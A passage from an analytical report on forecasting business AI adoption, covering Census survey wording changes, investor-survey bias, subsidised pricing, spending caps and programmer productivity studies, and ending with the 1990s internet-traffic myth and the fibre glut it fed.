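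A forecaster can use the same method to update the employment-weighted figure. Applying the October 2026 adoption rates for each firm size, as Willison gives them, to Allen's employment shares gives an estimate that the 23% of firms using AI account for about 34% of employment. The 34% is a minimum, because the calculation treats a firm with 300 workers and one with 300,000 as equally likely to use AI, and the largest firms adopt most. If the ratio of the employment-weighted rate to the share of firms were still 32 to 18, as it was in the winter, the figure would be about 41%.

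Weighting explains less of the 78% in the Atlanta survey, since 69% of the firms in that sample used AI even without employment weights. The rate is high mostly because of the mix of firms, 27% of which have at least 250 workers, and the long list of technologies. The Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), an interview with the economist John Haltiwanger, who worked on the Census study, describes a direct check. Among larger firms in industries that use AI heavily, the Census answers gave rates of 50% to 70%. This range includes the 58% from another Federal Reserve survey, which asks finance chiefs about AI investment.

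An employment-weighted rate still doesn't measure how many workers use AI. If 20 people at a 500-worker firm use a chatbot, all 500 count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which together employ 41% of workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI themselves. These figures are hard to reconcile because few firms have every worker using AI, so the share of workers who use it should be well below the share employed at firms where somebody does.

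The two surveys cover different populations, and the Census survey leaves out government offices, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either the people who answer for firms miss much of their staff's AI use, or individuals report use so slight that an employer wouldn't notice it. Allen thinks unapproved use no longer explains much, because executives report such high rates. But the Census form often goes to someone who knows less than an executive, so a forecaster should treat its rates as low estimates of use by workers.

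A forecast of how many businesses will use AI needs the firm-weighted rate. The employment-weighted rate is better for forecasting how many people will work at businesses that use AI, and forecasting how many people will use it themselves requires a survey of individuals.

### Two changes to the Census question

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". From November 17, 2025, it asked about use "in any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's reasons for the change. In test interviews, some businesses did not see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others answered no at first but were using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

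The rate rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Under the old question it had been rising by 3.9 points a year, which would have added less than one point in two months. More than six of the 7.3 points therefore came from the new wording. The rate then took eleven months, until early October 2026, to rise another 7.3 points.

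About 23% of American firms were using AI in August 2026. A forecaster who had joined the two series and extended the apparent trend would have expected half.

Multiplying the old figures by a constant to match the new ones does not work, because the new wording raised reported use by different amounts in different industries. Allen finds increases of 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, where firms apparently used AI in the office more than on the production line. The Bureau also never asked both questions in the same period. A government shutdown stopped the survey from October 1 to November 13, and it restarted with the new wording. The old series, which grew 68% in its last full year, is still useful for judging how fast adoption of AI in production was growing up to September 2025, but its levels don't belong on the same chart line as later figures.

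The question changed again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. Businesses now get a question about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The examples also changed from general terms such as machine learning to specific uses such as coding, marketing and pricing. The new examples might prompt more firms to say yes, while the new name might confuse some of them. The estimate was 24.6% before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% after it, which is well within the usual movement between panels. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "do not know" has reached 13.9%, up from 10–11% at the end of 2025, but that nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. Until more estimates arrive, it is safest to mark a break in October 2026 as well.

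### Firms' plans as a forecast

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives forecasters a prediction they can test. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with the rates that businesses reported six months later, from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and most recently close to expectations.

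According to figures from the paper reported by TechInformed, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, slightly more than a fifth of firms expected to use AI in the next six months, and a little above 21% reported using it between April and June 2026. The researchers see the more accurate forecasts as a sign that businesses are learning to judge their own uses for AI, but say they need a longer data series to confirm it.

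The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that expected use was, on average, within two percentage points of actual use. That error is small for a usage rate of 20% but large for a forecast of growth, because the national rate has recently risen by only three to five points in six months. In 2023, when about 4% of firms used AI, firms expected nearly twice the growth that followed, even though the error was only about half a percentage point.

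The most recent figures suggest that firms have started to underestimate their future AI use again. In the six months to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. The two estimates for October were 24.2% and 24.6%. In the spring, 19.8% of firms used AI, so those answering then expected growth of about three points at most, but use grew by more than four. Extending the trend since November would have given a forecast of 22.8%, about as good as the firms' own expectations. TechInformed reports that firms in finance and in professional services had already seen more growth by the second quarter of 2026 than they had expected.

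Plans to use AI may be more useful for spotting a change of pace. Goldschlag found that the share expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use did not speed up until the start of 2025. This is a single case, but extending a trend line cannot show a change of pace in advance.

Firms' stated plans are therefore a reasonable starting point for a six-month forecast of the national adoption rate, with a margin of at least two percentage points either way. If they differ from the recent trend, a forecaster should look for a cause, such as a new product or a price rise. They are weaker evidence for single industries, where Goldschlag puts the standard error at one to three points, as large as much of the growth firms expect. They don't cover the years beyond the six-month window, so a forecaster has to fit a curve to the survey data for those years.

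### Surveys by interested parties

Two of the most widely cited surveys of business AI come from venture capital firms that have invested in companies they rank. Menlo Ventures holds shares in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz holds shares in OpenAI. In *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Costa (2026) compares their results with other data and concludes that part of the disagreement favors the companies each publisher has invested in.

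| Source | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Share of companies' spending on language models | 27% | 40% |
| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | Share of large companies using the lab's models in production | 78% | 44% |
| Independent panel of about 1,000 companies | Share of companies using the lab | About 85% | About 55% |
| Ramp, December 2025 | Share of businesses paying the lab | 36.8% | 16.7% |

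Each investor's survey puts the AI company it invested in ahead, but that alone is weak evidence of bias, because one survey measures spending and the other counts customer companies. Both could be accurate if Anthropic's average customer spent about 2.6 times as much as OpenAI's. That is plausible, since Ramp found that Anthropic's biggest spenders were technology companies that pay by use.

To test a survey for bias, a forecaster needs a source that has no stake in the result and measures the same thing at about the same time. The Andreessen Horowitz survey has two rough matches, the independent panel and Ramp's payments data. The survey found 1.8 companies using OpenAI for each one using Anthropic, compared with 1.5 in the panel and 2.2 in Ramp's data. Its ratio lies between the other two, so the comparison shows no bias towards OpenAI. The test is weak, though, because the survey had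 100 respondents, which gives a margin of error of 8 to 10 points on each share, and Costa gives no separate reference for the panel, so readers can't easily check it.

Nobody has run a similar test on Menlo's figures. Such a test would need a neutral measure of how companies divide their spending between labs. FRED Blog reports that by October 2026 more businesses on Ramp were paying for Anthropic than for any other provider. This matches the direction of Menlo's survey, but it came almost a year later and doesn't show that Menlo's 40% was right in 2025.

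Bias is more likely to come from the choice of measure than from false answers. An investor in a company with a few heavy customers has a reason to publish shares of spending, while an investor in a company with many lighter customers has a reason to count customers. For a forecast of how far AI has spread, the size of the whole market matters more than how it is split between companies. Both investors gain if readers believe that the whole market is growing fast, so comparing their figures would not reveal an exaggeration they shared. Menlo's estimate that companies' spending on generative AI rose from $11.5 billion in 2024 to $37 billion in 2025 needs a check against a different kind of source, such as the revenue that the labs report.

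Consulting firms also have an interest in the results, though a milder one, because they sell advice on adopting AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) present McKinsey's latest survey in *The state of AI in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. The sample is enough to explain such a high rate. Benaich notes that 36% of the 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while more than half of American firms have fewer than five workers. The survey is more useful for comparing groups within it. Among respondents from large organisations, the share who reported scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among those from smaller organisations it stayed at 22%.

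### What an adoption rate leaves out

An adoption rate does not show who funds the use. Suppose a law firm buys chatbot subscriptions out of its fees, a start-up buys tokens with its investors' money, and a shop uses a free chatbot whose costs the lab's investors cover. Each adds the same amount to the Census rate. The Ramp index would count the law firm and the start-up alike and miss the shop. A rise in either measure is evidence that AI is spreading, but by itself it does not show whether end users or investment is driving the demand.

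A yes also doesn't show how heavily someone uses AI. The Real-Time Population Survey and the Atlanta survey do ask about frequency, and their answers suggest much use is light. In the Atlanta survey, 35% of executives said they used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. Yotzov and colleagues put the average for executives in four countries at 1.5 hours a week. Spending on AI is far more concentrated than time spent using it. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of American businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026, more than 600 times as much as the typical company. The top 10% spent about $650.

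Adoption and spending can also grow at different rates. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending on Ramp rose 1.65% in October 2026. At that pace, spending would grow about 22% in a year, whereas the median business's spending rose fourfold in the year to February. One month is too little to establish a new trend. But a forecaster who looked only at adoption rates, which rose throughout the summer and early autumn, would have no reason to suspect that spending growth was slowing.

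It is hardest to tell from these surveys whether firms will keep using AI. In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, which means many users could give it up without a measurable loss. The Census Bureau asks the same business about AI use four or five times in a year, so it could in principle count how many firms switch from yes to no, but its fortnightly estimates give only the net change. A rise from 20% to 22% might mean that 2 firms in every 100 started using AI and none stopped, or that 7 started and 5 stopped. In the second case, a quarter of the original users would have stopped, and the rate would start to fall once new users no longer outnumbered those stopping.

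## Testing whether use would last without subsidy

Adoption rates don't show how many firms would keep using AI at full cost. Firms have to decide whether to keep using it when a seller raises its price or limits use, free credits run out, a contract comes up for renewal, or management cuts the AI budget. All four happened to large groups of customers in 2025 and 2026.

### When the price is below the cost

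Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and the average subscriber uses $30 of computing. The company loses an average of $10 a month per subscriber, and its investors cover the loss unless another part of the business makes a profit. The company's reported revenue includes the $20 but doesn't show the $10 loss.

The average also doesn't show who receives the subsidy. Of 100 subscribers, 90 might use $10 of computing each and 10 might use $210 each. The light users then pay twice what they cost, and the heavy users receive the whole subsidy plus the excess that the light users pay. The table shows two ways to end the loss.

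| | Subscribers | Monthly revenue | Monthly computing cost | Paid by investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 100 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Price rises to $30 and 25 average subscribers leave | 75 | $2,250 | $2,250 | $0 |
| Price stays at $20 and the 10 heaviest users get at most $110 of computing each | 100 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

The price rise cuts the number of users by a quarter but increases revenue, while the limit cuts computing by a third and leaves revenue and the number of users unchanged. Sellers have a good reason to prefer limits, because light users are the most likely to leave when the price rises. If all 25 users who left were light users, the company would still lose $500 a month. The subsidy could also end without any change for users if the cost of serving them fell by a third.

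How far prices are below cost is disputed. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, writes that model providers are in effect subsidising tokens to win customers. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a sceptical blog post, argues that they can no longer afford to.

Anthropic's accounts contradict this for the company as a whole. In the first half of 2026, it spent only $2.4 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue on serving customers. That is a margin of 85%, the figure Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, or about 68% after the cloud companies take their fees. Subscriptions as a group probably cover their cost too. About 21% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who don't pay by use, which would be about $3.4 billion for the half-year. That would cover the entire $2.4 billion of serving costs even if those customers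 had caused all of it.

Some heavy subscribers may still cost more than they pay. The $2.4 billion excludes training and may also exclude free users. OpenAI has published no comparable figure, and its $13.5 billion quarterly loss covers serving, research and everything else. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who believes that AI profits are "funded by investors rather than earned from customers". That can be true of the industry even if a lab earns a margin on every token, because investors still pay for much of the next model and the data centres.

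### A price rise or a usage limit

Most users who value the output will pay a higher price and drop only their least useful requests, while those drawn by the subsidy will leave or switch to something much cheaper. Start-ups are an exception because they can cover a price rise with investors' money until it runs out.

In June 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, began charging for its Copilot coding assistant by use. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) describes users' shock at what heavy use really costs. In August GitHub (2026) announced that it would reopen sign-ups for its business plans under new billing terms. It had probably closed them because it was short of computing capacity or losing money on heavy users, since a company short of customers would have kept sign-ups open.

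The bank Citi similarly moved from flat subscriptions to billing by use in June. *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026), summarising reporting by 404 Media, describes an internal email announcing that Citi had switched off Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on June 24. Staff kept cheaper models for coding and simple questions, so Citi would still answer yes to an adoption survey, even though its demand for the most expensive models did not last under the new prices.

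Prices have mostly been falling, however, which lets us test how use responds to lower prices instead. Fortune (2026) reports Ramp data showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March. According to Kharazian, the price fell another 21% in October while AI spending rose 1.65%, so businesses bought roughly 29% more tokens. They seem to have kept to a budget and bought as many tokens as it allowed. If they did the same when prices rose, a 25% increase would cut tokens by about a fifth and leave spending unchanged. This estimate is rough because part of the fall in price came from customers moving to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

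### The end of free credits

A free credit lets a customer use a paid service up to a certain value. When the credit expires, customers who found the extra use worthwhile should start paying for it, and use that depended on the credit should stop.

GitHub softened its June change with extra credits for three months. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) explains that the included monthly use then fell from $30 to $19 per Business licence and from $70 to $39 per Enterprise licence. The subscription price stayed the same. A company with 100 Business licences using all its credits therefore had to pay $1,100 a month more or cut its use by 37%.

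GitHub has not published how its customers responded to losing the credits. In Ramp's data, the top 10% of businesses raised their AI spending per employee by about 10% in September, to $813. A rise would be expected if customers paid for the lost credits, but Copilot is only one of many products in the total.

Microsoft's new default charges for small businesses that use its office Copilot could provide better evidence. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* that the default limit is 4,000 credits per user a month. The share of customers who lower that limit would be more informative than the revenue from the charges.

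### Contract renewal

At renewal, a buyer has seen a year of results and can leave without penalty. Buyers who benefit are likely to renew at the same size or larger. A company that bought AI as an experiment or to please its investors is more likely to shrink the contract or let it lapse.

Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* found that barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 still had it at the end of the year. For 2024 the share was more than 80%. Average contract values rose from about $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025. Ramp attributes the better retention partly to better products and partly to pressure from investors, executives and advisers to spend on AI. Companies that spend because of that pressure may stop once it ends.

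The retention figure also has a weakness, because a company that cuts its licences from 500 to 50 still counts as a subscriber. The large contracts of 2025 started coming up for renewal in 2026, and the useful figure would be how much those customers now spend compared with a year earlier. Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% is such a figure. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, so many of its customers make something like a renewal decision every month.

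*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites S&P Global research in which the share of companies dropping most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in a year. Retention can still be high, because a firm can cancel nine pilot projects and keep its chatbot subscription. A forecaster who counted announced projects would have overestimated lasting use.

### Employers that cap their AI budgets

If staff get real value from AI, a cap on spending should reduce the heaviest use but leave most spending in place, and managers will probably grant exceptions for work that needs more. If staff use AI mainly to look busy or meet a target, employers should be able to cut spending to almost nothing without losing much.

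Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months, then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee. One of its executives said the spending was getting "harder to justify". *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also capped use. *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' AI budgets from $300 to $200 a day in October while expanding its use of AI at work.

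According to a leaked memo described by Waterschoot (2026) in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, the consulting firm Accenture pays centrally for $29 of Claude per person each month, and anything more needs approval and comes out of a project's budget. Some staff had been spending as much as $1,000 a month. Accenture denies setting a firm limit and says the $29 is an example of one part of its funding.

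| Employer | Amount per person per month | Multiple of the median Ramp customer's $16.32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, some engineers | About $4,200 (21 working days) | 257 |
| Uber | $1,500 | 92 |
| Accenture, before project budgets | $29 | 1.8 |

These are upper limits, so average spending will be lower. Still, Apple and Uber are allowing far more than a typical firm spends, which suggests they think the tools are worth paying for. Accenture's arrangement is the most informative because each project must decide whether extra use is worth the money. If the staff who spent $1,000 a month can get most of it approved, clients' fees will pay for their use.

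The caps have so far slowed the growth of heavy spending without reversing it. According to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), the top 1% of Ramp's customers spent $9,873 per employee in July, 13% less in August, $9,568 in September and about $10,200 in October. Ramp has revised this series heavily (its first figure for July was $7,400), so the direction is more reliable than the amounts. SaaStr attributes the stall mainly to lower prices, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40%, enough for a customer with a fixed budget to complete two-thirds more tasks.

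None of this tests whether spending by companies that depend on investors would last. According to Kharazian, the top 1% of firms on Ramp account for 80% of what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of those firms are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Start-ups are overrepresented among Ramp's customers, so they probably make up a smaller share of the labs' total revenue. Even so, the finding suggests that their share is near the top of the 10% to 25% range estimated earlier, or above it. Only a shortage of venture capital would show how much of that spending would last, and there hasn't been one since the AI boom began.

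### Retention and depth of use

Workers can stop using AI while their employer keeps paying for it. ActivTrak (2026), which sells work-monitoring software, tracked 120,620 workers at 1,009 organisations from late 2025 to mid-2026. About 82% of AI users were still using it a quarter later. If the same share left every quarter and nobody came back, 46% would remain after a year. The true figure is probably higher, since long-time users of a tool are less likely to drop it.

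ActivTrak found that 27% of all the workers it tracked only asked AI questions, 14% had it draft content or carry out routine tasks, and 2% had built it consistently into several steps of their work. This last group makes up about 5% of AI users, though Young mistakenly repeats the 2% as a share of AI users.

That small group of deep users grew by 36% in one quarter, from 1,739 to 2,369 people. Only about 70% of its members stay at that level from quarter to quarter, so roughly half of the 2,369 had just reached it.

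Most use is much lighter. Young cites another ActivTrak analysis in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Short use can be valuable, as a quick search often is, but an employer could withdraw the tools without much disruption.

The heavy use seems to come more from people at work than from agents left running. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use holds steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at weekends, as does their card spending. This makes it less likely that much of the total is waste that nobody looks at, though people can waste tokens on weekdays too.

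### Two studies of programmers

Programming is the best place to look for results, because engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and their work leaves detailed records.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared what the two did afterwards. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install).

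The researchers explain the shrinking gains by human work that AI did not speed up, such as reviewing code and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two, a simplified version of their model is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

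If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code it would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for illustration, but the example shows why a firm might gain from its first tokens and get little from the next million, and why a sensible employer would cap use without ending it.

The researchers then checked whether people used the extra software. Four large app marketplaces had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

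*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company with 802 developers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging them into the product. The company put no limit on spending, so the study shows what happens when cost is not a constraint.

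Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then grew with use. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, after allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% to 18%, but these methods tend to understate a gain that grows with use.

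Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending on each one rose more than tenfold. Even so, $856 is small next to a programmer's pay. Each extra pull request cost about $37 in tokens if AI produced all of the increase since early 2025, or about $61 if AI produced only the 1.5-fold gain. The company's $856 average would also fit under Uber's $1,500 cap.

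The added work seems to have been real. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers did not undo a larger share of their changes. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The researchers could not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

### A lag or an absence of value

Defenders of AI spending reply that results lag while firms reorganise their work, as they did with earlier technologies. Demirer and colleagues' findings fit that reply, since a company could release more of the code it already has by adding reviewers or automating reviews. He and colleagues found that gains rose with use, which also fits.

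However, time alone did little to raise output at the company they studied. Developers' average output was 1.32 times its earlier level three months after they adopted AI, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much as before, while light users gained nothing. Some of this difference may be because productive people use AI more. But if results depend on heavy use, the passage of time will not help the many workers who spend less than half an hour a week with AI.

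A forecaster can separate a lag from an absence of value by looking for evidence on which the two explanations disagree:

| Evidence | If results lag | If there is little value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms with three years of AI use compared with one | Older users report larger gains | No difference |
| Software releases after a firm expands its review capacity | Releases catch up with code | Releases stay flat |
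| Apps launched in 2025 | They gain users in their second year | They stay unused |
| Renewal before results arrive | The firm renews and spends on training and reorganisation | The firm shrinks the contract or lets it lapse |

The evidence so far is incomplete. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. This is evidence against a short lag between adopting AI and seeing effects, but many of their firms had only recently adopted it. Demirer and colleagues have figures on new apps only for the first three months after launch, and they acknowledge that these can't separate poor apps from good ones that people have yet to discover.

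For programming, a lag is the more likely explanation, because the extra work passed the checks researchers could make and cost little per change. For office work in general, the evidence doesn't strongly favour either explanation. Customer service may settle the question sooner. Its share of the AI spending that Ramp can classify rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, and support departments already track how many requests they resolve and what each one costs. If those departments cut their AI spending in 2027, a lag will be a poor explanation, because they will have seen results within weeks.

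## What earlier forecasts of new technologies got wrong

Forecasters of earlier technologies also had to guess future use from capacity, sales and company statements, and their guesses were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Investors paid for far more railway in the 1840s, and far more optical fibre in the 1990s, than customers would need for years. Forecasts for mobile phones and solar power were many times too low. The best-documented mistake is a claim about internet traffic.

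### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated that "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." At that rate, traffic would grow by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, in a year.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, estimated internet traffic from the little data that was public. They multiplied 20 million home accounts by 25 hours online a month and a typical download speed, and got about 1,000 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). They doubled that to allow for offices. They also added up the traffic at the public exchange points, where networks pass data to each other, and found that it was growing by about 100% a year. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999), they concluded that traffic had grown about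 a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, and had roughly doubled each year before and after that.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold over four years, compared with 16-fold if it doubles every year. The table compares Odlyzko's estimates of traffic on American backbones (the long-distance trunk lines), from *Internet growth myths*, with what the claimed 100-day doubling would have produced from the same starting point.

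| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | If it had doubled every 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9–7.9 million |

The ranges are wide because carriers kept their figures private, but the claim is still more than a hundred times too high by 2000.

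Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* starts from the last reliable count, about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, when the US government still funded the backbone. If traffic had grown at that rate for six years, each of 500 million users would have been moving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that ran at 28,000 bits a second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

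### From one company's network to a government statistic

The Commerce Department took the number from a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi. Inktomi got it from Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNET, a large backbone carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, the white paper used no data from after 1996, so the Commerce Department was describing a spurt that had ended more than a year earlier.

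The department credited the estimate to UUNET on one page and stated it as fact on another. The Associated Press then reported it as something "the government said". *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen's *Wall Street Journal* investigation, found that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had also repeated the figure, and that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies. An investor who saw the claim in two government reports and a news story was therefore still relying on one company's estimate.

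Carriers then used the claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months to raise money and justify building. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, which was laying fibre across the United States, told financial analysts that this growth proved supply could not catch up with demand. In September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* that usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a millionfold increase. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange made a similar claim about his exchange in March 2000, while the exchange's website showed traffic taking about twice as long to double.

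TaoSecurity's *Words Matter*, a blog post that criticises the claim, wrongly traces it to a phone interview with a market research firm. The Commerce Department had used that interview for a projection of car sales.

### What the engineers meant

Some engineers who worked on these networks think critics have treated O'Dell unfairly. In 2010 Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network operators for their memories, and Yu (2010), in *off-topic*, replied that O'Dell's statement had been about UUNET's own traffic over a limited period. Yu, who had worked at UUNET and at a rival, pointed out that no carrier could measure any backbone but its own. Yu argued that if a short burst of growth had distorted the figures, it was wrong to assume that O'Dell meant to mislead. Another engineer, Min (2010), recalled that UUNET's data on traffic exchanged with other networks showed "3.5 x" for about two years.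 If that was growth per year, traffic was doubling about every 200 days, which was faster than the internet as a whole but half the claimed speed.

Odlyzko agreed that the claim concerned only UUNET but thought that, from 1997 on, it mostly described capacity rather than traffic. Odlyzko (2010) cites a 1998 conference where John Sidgmore, a WorldCom executive, was asked about traffic and answered about capacity, apparently without either him or the questioner noticing. Odlyzko adds that by the end of 2000, O'Dell himself was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

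Eightfold growth in capacity is also hard to believe over a long period. In 2001 UUNET advertised enough high-speed line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. Had that grown eightfold a year since 1994, UUNET would have started with about one mile. (Odlyzko's slides give an eighth of a mile, but they count seven years of growth instead of six.)

The engineers' objection is a good defence of O'Dell, whose figure was roughly right for the whole internet in 1995 and 1996, but not of the investors and officials who applied it to all traffic in later years. They also had a warning from Sidgmore himself, who said in an early 1998 interview that WorldCom's internet revenue was growing about twofold a year and UUNET's bandwidth tenfold. Coffman and Odlyzko noted that both could be true only if prices had fallen by a factor of five, which they had not, or if something unusual was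 happening inside the network. Capacity probably far exceeded what customers were paying for.

### Why the error lasted four years

Coffman and Odlyzko first published their estimate in October 1998, but the claim was still circulating at the end of 2000. One reason is that carriers treated their traffic data as proprietary, as Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains, so analysts had to work from incomplete figures. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, says there was no real public data after 1995. By its account, the true growth rate emerged only after five years, when companies' annual reports showed their hardware and bandwidth sales.

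According to Andrew Odlyzko's summary of the replies on the mailing list, by the late 1990s experienced engineers at large networks were sure the claim was false, because they could see the traffic that other networks exchanged with theirs. They kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, or because the claim helped them win budgets. One carrier, Genuity, feared that if it reported slower growth, people would think it was losing customers.

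AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Its own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its managers thought they were falling behind, but their market share was doubling each year. Any carrier that believed the claim would also have thought it was falling behind and had a reason to build faster.

A real shortage of equipment and lines made the claim more believable. The shortage caused part of the slowdown in 1997, and carriers responded with a burst of building in 1997 and 1998. Anyone who looked at capacity in those years saw explosive growth, although traffic was no longer growing that fast.

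### The fibre glut

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, carriers increased the length of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold, and better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* calculates that potential capacity therefore rose 500-fold, while demand rose fourfold.

Demand rose only fourfold because the internet was still a small part of the long-distance network. At the end of 1997 it used about 10% of the bandwidth. Voice calls used 45% and grew 10% a year, and companies' private data lines used 45% and grew 40% a year. Four years of growth gives:

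0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 0.66 + 1.73 + 1.60 ≈ 4.0

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even a 500-fold expansion of capacity would have fallen far short. The builders believed this growth rate, and their plans followed logically from it.

Dreazen reports that only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use by 2002, and that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. Installing some spare fibre was sensible, since digging the trench costs far more than adding strands to the cable. But most of the long-haul carriers went bankrupt. Odlyzko put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

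Internet use kept growing through the financial crash. American backbone traffic reached roughly 100,000 terabytes a month by late 2002, three to five times the December 2000 level, and telecoms companies' total revenue from services also kept rising. The Commerce Department's 1998 report was very wrong about traffic, but the forecast it repeated of one billion internet users by 2005 came true that year. The crash had little effect on how either traffic or user numbers turned out against the report.

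### Lending by Lucent and Nortel

The equipment makers also had reason to misread demand because they were lending customers the money to buy. Lucent Technologies was the largest, with revenue of $38.3 billion in 1999 (Lazonick and March, *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*). Treasury & Risk (2002) describes how Lucent's sales staff overrode warnings about customers' credit and offered Lucent-backed finance to keep revenue growing at the double-digit rates investors liked.

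Lucent's promised lending to customers reached $8.1 billion before the company cut it to $5.3 billion by September 2001, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. Its Canadian rival Nortel had promised $4.1 billion at the end of 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million.

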